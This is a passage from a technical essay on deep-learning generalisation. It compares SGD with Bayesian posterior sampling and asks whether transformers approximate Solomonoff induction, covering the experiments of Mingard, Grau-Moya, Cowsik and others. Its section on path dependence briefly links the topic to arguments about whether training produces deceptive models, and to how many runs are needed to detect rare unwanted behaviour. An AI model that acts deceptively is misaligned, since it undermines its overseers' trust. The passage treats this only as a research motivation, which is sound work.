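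Guess & Check satisfies the premise by construction. The toy evolution of Ebtekar and colleagues also satisfies it, because selection there removes creatures but never changes them. Gradient descent instead alters a network until the errors are gone, so P_SGD(f | S) depends on how many starting points lead to f, which may differ from the share of weights that compute f.

Gradient training follows the prior under special conditions. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like a known method for sampling from the posterior if the noise in its gradients were equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which first approaches an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings,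 the distribution of the weights during this second phase approximates a posterior. However, this result only describes the spread around one of a deep network's many optima.

### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the premise by counting how often training produced each function. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and stopped as soon as it classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They repeated this a million times, starting from new random weights, and recorded each trained network's answers on 100 test images. They treated each of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible patterns of answers as a separate function. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes the function prior of an infinitely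 wide network.

The same few tens of patterns made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each of these patterns usually agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average pattern has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the posterior samples 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews.

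The match is less remarkable than the number 10³⁰ makes it seem. Any two learners that are 98% accurate will mostly produce patterns with few errors. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so a pattern's probability is close to the product of one probability per image. Agreement over hundreds of patterns then amounts to agreement about which of the 100 images are hard. Similar accuracy did not guarantee even that agreement. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, a model of gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Its error was 1.69%, but it never produced the patterns that made up about a third of SGD's results.

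Wide networks of this kind can fit their data while their hidden layers stay close to their random starting values. In later experiments for his thesis, Mingard trained a convolutional network on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The trained networks and the posterior samples had similar overall accuracy but got different images right. The posterior samples misclassified two images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks misclassified them about 5% of the time. Mingard attributes the difference to feature learning, in which training changes the hidden layers and so changes the features that the last layer combines. In another of his examples, a network with frozen random hidden layers needs about 1,000 neurons before its last layer to fit a set of handwritten digits, but only 20 if training can change every layer. He concludes that the function prior cannot by itself explain generalisation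 once features change.

Training can also depart from posterior sampling even without feature learning. Mingard repeated the comparison with the chaotic tanh networks, whose function prior is only weakly biased towards simple functions. With the widest spread of starting weights he tried, a single posterior sample misclassified 41.0% of digits on average, while a trained network misclassified 9.81%. A majority vote over many posterior samples would have done about as well as training. Training here acted like an average over the posterior. Solomonoff induction also predicts by averaging over its posterior, so this departure is no objection to comparing the two. But it does mean that one cannot use the function prior to predict a trained network's error by considering a single posterior sample.

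### Training without gradients

Removing gradients altogether isolates the prior more directly. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2023) did this with Guess & Check, which draws random weights until the network fits the training data. The network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and it had to separate two classes of images after 2 to 32 training examples. Larger training sets are impractical for this method because random guessing fits 32 two-class labels only once in 4.3 billion tries. LeNet could fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, but the networks that Guess & Check found generalised about as well as those trained with SGD.

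This comparison holds only between networks with similar training loss, measured after rescaling the weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge in a talk that SGD does much better when the losses aren't matched, because most Guess & Check solutions have a higher loss. They also trained networks on up to 1,000 examples using methods that change weights at random or one at a time and keep improvements. Accuracy was again similar to SGD's, but they note that these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis, because these methods, like SGD, change the weights step by step.

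In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein traced much of the similarity to the starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network and produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the answers are right, the gradients vanish and SGD in effect stops early. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from these weights reached 83.6% test accuracy and Guess & Check 82.8%. With a standard, smaller starting scale, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess & Check did not improve, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change this network's classifications. The function prior was therefore the same at both scales, and the whole gain came from training. Chance accuracy is 50%, so the prior alone gives a substantial improvement, but SGD from the smaller weights removed over three-quarters of the remaining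 errors.

Extra width improved SGD in these experiments and left Guess & Check mostly unaffected, while extra depth harmed both about equally. The width result agrees with what Alexander and colleagues proved for matrix factorisation. In matrix factorisation, however, depth helped Guess & Check, so the effect of depth seems to vary with the architecture.

Posterior sampling can nonetheless generalise without help from an optimiser. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves this for deep ReLU networks with continuous weights, extending an argument by Buzaglo and colleagues about spare neurons. Suppose a network of width w and depth d explains the data, and we draw a larger network uniformly from all networks of width W and depth D that fit n examples. Apart from constants and logarithms, the larger network's error is at most wdWD/n. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator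 is 300,000, compared with about nine million weights in the larger network.

The theorem also covers wrong labels, but the bound is then roughly Wε, where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. At a width of W = 1,000, the bound becomes uninformative once one label in a thousand is wrong. The proof is about random sampling and does not show whether gradient descent produces anything like a random sample.

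### Parity and the missing gradient

For some functions, the gradient contains almost no information about how to change the weights. One example is parity. Each input has n bits, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner has to find out which k bits are relevant.

With n = 100 and k = 10, there are 1.73 × 10¹³ possible sets of relevant bits. Specifying one takes 44 bits, plus a short program that multiplies the chosen inputs. A learner that could check every set would need few examples, because a wrong set has a 50% chance of matching each random example. After 64 examples, the expected number of wrong sets that still fit is less than one millionth.

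Now suppose we train a network on squared error. At any setting of the weights, the only part of the gradient that depends on the target is the average of the label times g(x), where g(x) measures how strongly one weight affects the output for input x. Different parities are uncorrelated, because the product of two of them averages zero over random inputs. A single function g cannot correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions. The squares of its correlations with all parities add up to the average of g². If that average is 1, the typical correlation with one of our 1.73 × 10¹³ candidates is at most

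1/√(1.73 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

An average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m, so detecting this signal takes something like 17 trillion examples.

With k = 2, there are only 4,950 candidates, and about 5,000 examples are enough. Raising k to 10 adds about 32 bits to the program. Learning with the universal prior then requires about 32 more examples, but gradient training needs twice as many examples for each extra bit, so its total rises by a factor of 3.5 billion.

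The failure comes from the gradient, not just from the network's prior. A student network with 100 hidden neurons and 64 possible values per weight computes this parity if 1,111 of its weights and biases have the right values, at six bits each. By the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues, Guess & Check would need at most about 46,000 examples to get the error below 10% with 95% confidence, though it would have to draw an astronomical number of random networks. So the posterior can favour a good solution long before the gradient points to it. The argument applies only to weights chosen without knowledge of the target, and the signal can grow once a network has picked up some relevant bits by luck. But it contradicts the training claim in its general form, since gradient descent can be unable to learn a function that has a very short program.

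### How long the starting weights matter

A sampler that follows the posterior must eventually lose all trace of its starting point, but gradient descent can retain one. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano et al., 2026) shows this in a network that computes abx with two weights, a and b, where exact gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes a² − b². If the target is f(x) = x, a start at a = b = 0.1 ends at a = b = 1, while a start at a = 2 and b = 0 ends near a = 2.06 and b = 0.49. Both runs learn the target, but their final weights differ because their starting weights did.

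Das and colleagues measured the same effect in ResNet-9, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the random starting weights by 25 factors, from 0.1 to 2.5, and trained ten networks at each scale for every combination of five optimisers and five batch sizes. With plain SGD, a small step size and batches of 128 images, training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) barely changed the difference.

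These networks use batch normalisation, so the scale of the starting weights should hardly affect the function prior. If SGD sampled from the posterior, test accuracy would be nearly the same at every scale. Instead it fell by over 26 points, which is strong evidence that SGD does not sample from the posterior when networks are trained this way.

Other training methods reduced or removed the dependence. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, reduced the gap to 4.3 points, and SGD with a larger step size and strong weight decay reduced it to 0.3. A standard recipe with large steps, momentum, weight decay and distorted copies of the images brought it to zero and gave the study's best test accuracy, 94.2%.

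Das and colleagues explain the pattern by how much regularisation builds up during training. For weight decay, they measure this as the decay strength λ times the sum of all step sizes. A gap of 17.4 points remained when this total was about 0.94, and less than one point when it was about 4.7. In the two-weight network, a² − b² is multiplied by e⁻² for each unit of the total, so 15% would remain in the first case and under 0.01% in the second. They present the formulas as an organising principle, not a theorem about ResNets.

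They conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the map between weights and functions. This goes further than their evidence. An ideal posterior sampler also forgets its starting weights, yet its results depend entirely on how much volume each function occupies, so forgetting the start is compatible with both explanations. Separating them would require comparing samples from the posterior with the functions that the well-tuned networks compute.

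### Measuring path dependence

Path dependence is how much the final model depends on the route training took, beyond the data and the architecture. Some arguments about whether training produces deceptive models depend on how strong this effect is. Different results from repeated runs don't prove path dependence, because Guess & Check also gives a different function each time, even though it has no training route.

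Forking a training run gives a better test. Suppose 60% of finished networks answer A on some unusual input and 40% answer B. We train twenty networks for 1,000 steps, make several copies of each, and finish training every copy with the examples in a different random order. If copies of the same network always agree, the first 1,000 steps determined the answer. If the copies of every network split 60 to 40, those steps had no influence on it. Results in between show how much of the variation was settled by step 1,000, and repeating the test at other steps shows when the outcome becomes fixed.

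The choice of test inputs matters because nearly all good networks agree on ordinary test images. Mingard's CIFAR-10 comparison shows that functions with equal accuracy can still differ. Das and colleagues' comparison of starting scales captures one kind of path dependence, but it measures only accuracy and varies only one feature of the starting point. Rare outcomes also take many runs to detect. If one run in a hundred produces a model with some unwanted behaviour, it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Das and colleagues cite a set of fifty pretraining runs of language models, which would miss such an outcome about 60% of the time.

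### Grokking and weight decay

Path dependence can also fade long after the network fits its training data. The best-known case is grokking, which researchers at OpenAI described in 2022. A small transformer trains on part of a table of modular sums, where each sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 19, so 12 + 15 = 8. It soon gets every training example right but does badly on the rest of the table. Much later, sometimes after a hundred times as many steps, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbs to nearly 100%.

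Weight decay offers a natural explanation. Memorising requires more weight for every additional example, whereas a general method for adding requires the same amount however many examples there are. Suppose memorising requires one unit of squared weight per example and the general method requires 150 in total. Weight decay then favours memorising when there are 100 examples and the general method when there are 250. Once the network fits the data, the error has little effect on the weights, so the small but constant pull of weight decay can move the network towards the solution with less squared weight. This also accounts for part of the delay, since with a step size of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.1, a weight that nothing else affects takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

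But weight decay does not explain why the network memorises first, because the order depends on which solution gradient descent reaches sooner. Training can also fail to find a solution with a lower objective value, as the failed searches of Shaw and colleagues demonstrate. Weight decay is not necessary for grokking, since researchers have observed grokking in networks trained without it.

Grokking is also not evidence that weight decay finds short programs. Musat's theorem links the smallest weights to program length only for looped networks, and only in a limit far beyond practical sizes. In the discrete networks that Mingard studies, weight decay penalises the length of the shortest logical formula. This length is greatest for parity, so weight decay pushes these networks away from parity even though a very short program can compute it.

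### When the model makes its own data

Every experiment so far in this section used a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour early in training determines what data it gets later, so there is no fixed S on which to condition a posterior.

This feedback can create path dependence even when nothing favours one behaviour over another. Suppose an agent has two strategies that always earn the same reward. It starts each with a weight of one, chooses between them in proportion to their weights, and adds one to the weight of whichever it used. This process is called Pólya's urn. The proportion of choices that go to the first strategy settles in the long run, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and the first few choices have the most influence. Training also cannot reinforce a strategy the agent never tries, however simple or highly rewarded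 it is, and an agent that tries a strategy once in a million episodes on average has only a 9.5% chance of trying it at all in 100,000 episodes.

For language models, one result does resemble Bayesian conditioning. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities π₀. If r(y) is the reward for an answer y and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives y a probability proportional to

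π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β).

This has the form of a posterior with π₀ as the prior. With β = 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by about 22,000, so an answer with a prior probability of one in a million rises to 2.2% if every other answer gets a reward of 0.

However, π₀ is an already trained model's distribution over answers, whereas the function prior of an untrained network is a distribution over whole functions. Two models can give the same probabilities on every training prompt, and so satisfy the formula equally well, but behave differently on new prompts. The formula also describes the optimum rather than the model that training reaches, so there is again a gap between the posterior and the result of gradient descent. To measure this gap, researchers would have to repeat entire runs, including data collection, because a second network trained on the first one's recorded data would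 be learning from a fixed dataset.

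## Do trained transformers predict like Solomonoff induction?

Even if gradient descent often fails to find short programs in the space of weights, a network might still learn to look for short explanations of its input. A language model given three English words with their French translations will usually translate a fourth, even though its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the in-context claim is that it works roughly like Solomonoff induction.

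### Two coins and a Bayesian mixture

Suppose we generate each training sequence by picking one of two biased coins at random and tossing it many times. Coin A gives a 1 with probability 3/4, and coin B gives a 1 with probability 1/4. We train the network to predict each toss from the earlier ones, without telling it which coin we picked.

Bayes' rule gives the best possible predictions. A 1 is three times as likely from coin A as from coin B, so each 1 multiplies the odds that the coin is A by three, and each 0 divides them by three.

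| Tosses so far | Odds on coin A | Probability of coin A | Probability that the next toss is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1:1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 3:1 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 11 | 9:1 | 90% | 70% |
| 110 | 3:1 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 1101 | 9:1 | 90% | 70% |
| 11011 | 27:1 | 96.4% | 73.2% |

The last column averages the two coins' predictions, weighted by how probable each coin is. After 1101, this is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7.

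A network can arrive at the same numbers without having Bayes' rule built in. Among a million training sequences, about 58,600 start with 1101, and coin A produced about 52,700 of them. About 41,000 of the 58,600 continue with a 1, which is 70%. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the frequency, so a network that minimises it must give a 1 a probability of 70% after 1101. By the same reasoning, for any collection of sources, the mixture that weights each source by its share of the training data has the lowest average loss.

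We can learn little about how a network works internally from the fact that its predictions match the mixture's. In this example, the best prediction depends only on how many more ones than zeros have appeared, so a network could track this difference without representing either coin.

In-context learning can also be perfectly Bayesian and still be far from universal, because the mixture covers only the sources it contains. On the sequence 010101…, the two-coin mixture alternates between giving the correct symbol a probability of 50% and 37.5%. It loses about 1.2 bits per symbol on average, compared with one bit for always assigning each symbol 50%, and it never improves.

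### Training on random programs

To make the range of sources as wide as they could, Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions. These move left or right along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, open or close a loop, and print the current number. They chose each instruction only when the running program reached it and skipped unmatched loop brackets, so every random program runs. Each program could use 200 memory cells and 1,000 steps, and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The networks received only the programs' output.

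They trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The recurrent networks were a plain version, the LSTM (which has gates that protect its memory), one with an external stack, and one with an external tape. They trained each of the five kinds in three sizes, with three random starts per size. The largest transformer had six layers and represented each symbol with 256 numbers. Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in total.

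Nobody can compute Solomonoff induction's own loss on these sequences, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound. They removed useless instructions from the program behind each sequence and counted log₂7, or about 2.8 bits, for each one that remained. A program with 20 remaining instructions gives a bound of about 56 bits. Every network's average loss was below this bound, and larger networks generally had lower loss than smaller ones. This is a real achievement, because the networks had no access to the programs. But Grau-Moya and colleagues call the bound loose. Many programs can print the same output, and Solomonoff induction combines the probabilities from all of them, so its true loss could be much lower.

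In a second experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues compared networks' predictions with exact Bayesian ones. They trained the networks on data from random sources in which the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, for example with one probability after 0, another after 01 and a third after 11. A method called context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture over all such sources up to a chosen memory length. The largest transformer's predictions were almost identical to the exact ones, and the largest LSTM's were close. This is their best evidence that transformers learn Bayesian prediction, because they could calculate the right answer independently. However, the mixture is over sources with short memories, not over programs as in Solomonoff induction.

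Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks at once, including reversing strings and adding binary numbers, and the largest transformer did best by a clear margin. They then took networks trained only on program outputs and tested them on the other two kinds of data. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks and LSTMs to the short-memory sources. They conclude that the networks had learned reusable patterns. But they compared the networks with uniform random guessing, and they describe the transformers' gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks as small.

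The transformers, trained on sequences of 256 symbols, did badly on longer ones. In sequences of 1,024 symbols, their predictions deteriorated rapidly after the first 256, and their performance was often an order of magnitude worse than that of other networks. A universal predictor should improve as it reads more. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest a less damaging explanation. These transformers used a fixed code for each position, and they had never processed the codes for positions above 256.

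An experiment in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) supports this explanation. Transformers with a different positional encoding learned to predict the next state of randomly generated Turing machines, and they were almost always right on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. The experiment tested only single steps, so small errors could still accumulate over a long computation.

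A more serious limitation is that most random programs print only regular patterns. Grau-Moya and colleagues estimate that only about one in 5,000 prints anything else. At that rate, the 64 million training sequences contained about 12,800 other outputs, and a test set of 6,000 sequences contained about one. The average results therefore almost entirely reflect how well the models predict regular patterns.

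Grau-Moya and colleagues designed a better sampler, which raised the share of interesting outputs from 0.02% to 2.5%, but they had not yet retrained their networks with it. They also proved that the prior stays universal under such a sampler, much as it does under the biased coin in the theorem Sterkenburg cites.

### What a low average loss can hide

Real networks get close to the lowest possible loss but don't reach it, and a theorem in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* shows how much the remaining gap can matter. Suppose a program with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ generates about one in a million training sequences. A network recognises the program's output after a few symbols, but then replaces its next 10,000 predictions with coin flips. This adds 10,000 bits of loss on that program's output, but only about 0.01 bits per sequence when averaged over the training data, which is too little to notice.

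In general, if a network's average loss over whole sequences is η bits above the minimum, its total squared error on a source of complexity K can be as large as a constant times

K + η2^K.

By the theorem, the second term is unavoidable for infinitely many sources. The extra error it allows doubles with each extra bit of complexity, whereas without it each bit would add only a fixed amount to the limit on the error. However, when sources are weighted by their share of the training data, the average extra error is only of order η. A near-perfect training loss therefore guarantees good predictions for common sources but almost nothing for rare ones.

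This weakens any argument that low loss implies universality, because universality is a guarantee about each source separately. The same work supports using a better sampler. If no source is more than C times as common in testing as in training, the extra error is at most of order log C + Cη. Making unusual programs more common in training reduces C for tests that contain many of them.

### A generator that adapts to the learner

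*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed sampler with a second network. It describes the closest earlier work as *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), which found that models trained only on the results of repeated random computation predicted real data better as they grew.

In the new method, a transformer called the generator writes programs in a language similar to BrainPhoque, and another transformer, the learner, predicts the bytes they print. Both start from random weights. To reward the generator, Cowsik and colleagues calculate how each output would change the learner's weights and compare this with how the weights have moved over the latter half of training so far. The highest rewards go to outputs that extend what the learner has recently been learning. Outputs that the learner has mastered would hardly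 change the weights, and random bytes would push them in unrelated directions, so both earn little reward. They first considered rewarding outputs that the learner finds hard to predict, but a program can earn that reward by printing random bytes.

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on text, images, speech, music, DNA and computer code without training it on any of them, though they used web text and DNA to choose the training settings, which gave the method a little indirect help from real data. The learner's loss fell predictably as they used more computing power. On web text, the excess over the lowest loss the method could reach shrank in proportion to (computing power)^(−0.123), so ten times the computing power removed about a quarter of it. Published exponents for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. The larger exponent means faster improvement but not better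 predictions, because a learner trained only on programs lacks facts about the world and its loss levels off at a higher value.

To compare with a fixed universal prior, they trained other learners on random programs in the same language, with shorter programs more likely. These learners improved much more slowly. A sample of 164 million random programs produced 1,526 arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The adaptive generator had generated all five kinds by round 512, after roughly half a million new programs.

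The self-play learner was also better at in-context learning than models trained on the fixed prior, which showed little sign of it on any of the following tasks. From examples in its input, the self-play learner reached almost 100% accuracy at reversing strings, simulating a stack and looking up items it had read earlier. It also learned to find the maximum, minimum and sum of numbers. On sums, it began to predict the four low-order bits correctly after about four examples and the four high-order bits by eight. A third group of models, trained on random grammars, predicted text and code better than the self-play learner but did worse on images, music and speech.

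These results strengthen the case that a transformer can learn broadly useful prediction without natural data, but the useful training data came from a distribution that search had moved away from the simple, fixed prior over programs. With unlimited data and capacity, training on the fixed prior would eventually work as well, because it contains the same programs. A network with limited data and capacity mostly learns what is common in its data, and most interesting programs are extremely rare under the fixed prior. The models also had fewer than 25 million weights, and Cowsik and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for larger ones.

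### Bias that comes before the data

Training on program outputs does not remove the need for an initial bias, as Ebtekar and colleagues argue. A lookup table illustrates the point.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols. With an alphabet of 17 symbols, about 10³¹⁵ such sequences are possible. A lookup table could store how often each symbol followed each beginning in the training data, and guess uniformly after any other beginning. No network can have a lower training loss than this table, but the table does no better than chance once a new sequence departs from every training sequence. The table also satisfies the theorem that training on program outputs converges to the capped universal prior, whose proof counts frequencies in the same way.

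The difference between the table and a transformer on unfamiliar sequences must therefore come from the transformer and its training method. More or better programs would enlarge the table without changing this. In the experiments of Cowsik and colleagues, the network's bias also affects which data are chosen, because the generator's reward depends on what the learner can learn. The initial bias could be fairly simple. For instance, a tendency to apply the same operation at many positions might be enough to generalize from the outputs of some loops to those of others.

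### Do ordinary language models do the same?

Ordinary language models learn mostly from human-written text, so they should approximate a mixture over the sources of that text, by the argument from log loss. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that these models' in-context learning could indicate rough Solomonoff induction. They add that human text suits human tasks, which a universal machine does not necessarily favour.

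Young and Witbrock propose several hypotheses, the boldest being that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method of sequence prediction. Without the comparison to other methods, this hypothesis would have little content because, as Solomonoff remarked in a passage they quote, nearly every method of induction can count as an approximation of his.

Their positive case starts from proofs that networks can emulate any Turing machine. They add the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains smaller networks that would perform about as well as the whole if trained alone. Training could then resemble Solomonoff induction by finding the relevant programs and giving them more weight. They suggest combining programs in one network by averaging the weights of networks that each emulate one program.

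This last step fails in general. In the network f(x) = a·w·x, the settings a = w = 1 and a = w = −1 both compute f(x) = x, but their average, a = w = 0, computes f(x) = 0. The rest of the argument shows at most that a network might contain suitable programs, not how much weight each one gets.

Young and Witbrock acknowledge evidence against their view. Computer scientists rank tasks by the memory required, from a fixed number of states, through a stack, to an unlimited tape. Delétang and colleagues found experimentally that transformers generalise well on tasks that need only a fixed number of states, and less well as the memory requirement grows. Real networks also store numbers with limited precision, which limits their memory, and a combined network may not be able to track many programs' states at once. Young and Witbrock also cite the poor performance of Grau-Moya's transformers on long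 sequences.

They therefore offer weaker hypotheses. A transformer might behave like a Solomonoff predictor with limited memory, or like a Bayesian mixture of simpler machines such as finite-state automata, which have a fixed number of states and no other memory. Or training might find programs for simpler machines more quickly and so give them too much weight. The automaton hypothesis fits the evidence better than the original one. If it is correct, transformers should fail on patterns that require an ever-growing count.

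*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) claims to prove that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. The proof uses the equivalence between prediction and compression. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor by giving shorter codes to likelier symbols. The length of the compressed file is about equal to the predictor's total log loss in bits. For example, a hundred tosses of coin A take about 82 bits under the two-coin mixture. A language model with lower loss therefore compresses text better, but the receiver needs the same model to recover the text, and the compressed file's length doesn't include a description of that model.

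For each text x, Wan and Mei build a program from the trained model, the compressed text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed for continuing the text. They move the model into the universal machine so that it no longer adds to the program's length. Summing these programs' weights over all seeds gives M̄(x), which cannot exceed Solomonoff's M(x) because the sum for M(x) includes these programs and others. Lower loss on x shortens the compressed text and raises M̄(x), and from this they conclude that training approximates Solomonoff's prior. In a second theorem, they derive the model's next-token probabilities from M̄ and conclude that the model approximates Solomonoff induction.

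The proof assumes a machine that already contains the trained weights. On an ordinary machine chosen before training, each of these programs would have to include the weights itself. A billion weights at 16 bits each take 16 billion bits, which would reduce each program's prior probability by a factor of 2 to the power of 16 billion. The invariance theorem covers this change of machine, but the constant is enormous and differs for every model.

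The step from M̄ to M also lacks an argument. M̄ could rise with training and still be far below M. It cannot rise everywhere, because a model that gives more probability to its training texts has to give less to other strings. Wan and Mei's formula for the compressed length also adds two bits per token. After 1,000 tokens, that puts M̄ at least about 2,000 bits below the minimum guaranteed for M on the machine with the built-in weights. Their next-token formula avoids this problem only because the same factor applies to every possible next token and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

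We can test the argument by replacing the trained model with a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half. The construction still works, and the algebra again returns the predictor's own probabilities. If M̄ approximated M here, Solomonoff induction would also give 0 and 1 a probability of one half after a million zeros, which is false. Wan and Mei restrict their theorem to sufficiently trained models, but they do not say how low the loss must be or prove that any achievable loss is low enough. They show that a better predictor is a better compressor, but they do not prove their further conclusion about Solomonoff induction.

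They also report that language models classify text better when prompted with examples on which they had low confidence. This may be useful, but it is weak support for the theory, because many kinds of learner gain more from examples they find difficult.

### An experiment that would separate the two

A universal predictor and a mixture over familiar patterns can have nearly the same average loss. Their predictions differ on sequences that short programs can generate but that do not resemble anything common in training, so a good experiment would concentrate on these sequences.

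The researchers would first fix a programming language and limits on program length and running time, so that nobody could choose the language to suit the network. They would then sample programs and keep those whose outputs neither context tree weighting nor a mixture of small automata can compress well. If one output in 5,000 is irregular, ten million programs would give at most about 2,000 candidates. The researchers would exclude the candidates from the training data and pair each with a familiar pattern whose program has the same length and running time.

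The test would measure total regret as each sequence gets longer. For a universal predictor, total regret should level off on both sequences in a pair, at no more than roughly the length of the program. For a mixture over familiar patterns, it should level off on the familiar sequence but keep growing on the other.

Suppose the program for the sequence with a 1 at every square position takes 60 bits in the chosen language. A predictor that knows only the overall share of ones loses about 205 bits over the first 1,024 symbols and about 476 over the first 4,096. A universal predictor for that language loses at most about 60 bits, however long the sequence. On a single short sequence, a predictor could score well just by guessing the share of ones, so the growth of the regret matters more than its value at any one point.

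A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so running time should be considered separately from program length. Regret might level off for fast programs but keep growing for slow ones of the same length. That would be evidence for a prior that penalises computation as well as length. Such a prior is closer to Jacot's circuits than to Solomonoff's programs.

The experiment is harder to run on an ordinary language model, because nobody can remove all square numbers from its web training data. Testing on the output of freshly sampled programs would avoid most of this problem, but without selecting among the programs it would reveal little, since most random programs print simple repetitions and even untrained transformers have some preference for those.

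The six in-context tasks of Cowsik and colleagues come closest to the proposed test, because nobody chose the training programs with those tasks in mind. But the generator may have produced similar programs anyway, and success rates do not show whether regret stays within the program's length. The in-context claim would be much more credible if a transformer passed the test on many unrelated families of programs. A transformer whose regret kept growing on even one short program within the stated limits would lack the universal guarantee for that machine.

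## What a rigorous theory of generalisation must show

Solomonoff's guarantee covers a predictor that keeps learning from a sequence. Most trained networks process new inputs with fixed weights, so a theory of why they succeed has to connect short descriptions to low error on those inputs, with numbers that others can check. The Occam bound, an old theorem in learning theory, makes this connection for any learner. Working through it shows what a theory of deep learning would need, though the bound is not itself such a theory.

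### The Occam bound

Suppose we fix a code before collecting any data, and the code gives each hypothesis h a description of L bits. No description is the beginning of another, so the weights 2^(−L) of all hypotheses add up to at most one. We then draw n independent examples from some distribution. For a single hypothesis chosen in advance, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

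We accept a total risk of ε that the bound fails, and give each hypothesis a share ε × 2^(−L) of it. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives

t = √((L ln 2 + ln(1/ε))/(2n)).

The shares add up to at most ε, so with probability at least 1 − ε, every hypothesis has a gap between true and training error of at most its own t. This includes the hypothesis that training picks, whatever the training method.

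For a network with a description of 8 million bits (one megabyte) and ε = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.53 with 10 million examples and at most 0.053 with a billion. The first bound is worthless for a two-class task, because guessing already gives an error of 0.5. If the network makes no training errors, the counting argument of Buzaglo and colleagues replaces the square root with (L ln 2 + ln(1/ε))/n, which is 0.0055 for a billion examples.

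The proof fails if someone chooses the code after seeing the data. A reference machine rigged to give a memorising network a one-bit program would appear to guarantee a gap of at most 4.3 percentage points after 1,000 examples, whatever the network did on new inputs. A theory based on program length therefore has to name its machine in advance, and it fails if its predictions hold only on a machine picked afterwards. This requirement is easy to meet. A theorist could list a million candidate machines beforehand and use whichever turned out best, which would add only 20 bits to the program length. Goldblum and colleagues make a similar calculation for choosing the best of 100 million models with 20,000 held-out examples. Naming one model takes 27 bits, so the formula limits the gap to 2.4 percentage points with 99% probability (they give a looser figure of 3.4).

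### Guarantees for networks of real size

A rigorous theory of generalisation must give a useful limit on the error when the numbers for an actual network are put into it. Theorists call a bound vacuous if its limit is no better than guessing. The Occam bound can be checked this way because everything in it is measurable. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes the procedure: train a network with any optimiser, record its training error, compress the network, and put the file size into the formula. Marking where the file ends adds only about 46 bits to a file of 8 million bits. Musat's theorem and Bushnaq's constructions, by contrast, involve constants or factors that could be large for networks of practical size.

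Some bounds pass this test. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues proved in 2022, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. With 50,000 training images and no training errors, the formula above would give that figure only if the network's description fit into about 4,000 bits (500 bytes). PAC-Bayes bounds, a related family, can reduce the number of bits by replacing the single network with a distribution of good ones. Bushnaq gets the same saving from volumes of weights.

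The derivation needs errors within a fixed range, but a language model's log loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the next token a probability close to zero. One remedy is to mix the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. With 50,000 possible tokens and a share of 10%, the loss on a token cannot exceed 19 bits. The one-megabyte model above would then have a gap of at most about one bit per token after a billion independent tokens. For comparison, uniform guessing loses 15.6 bits per token.

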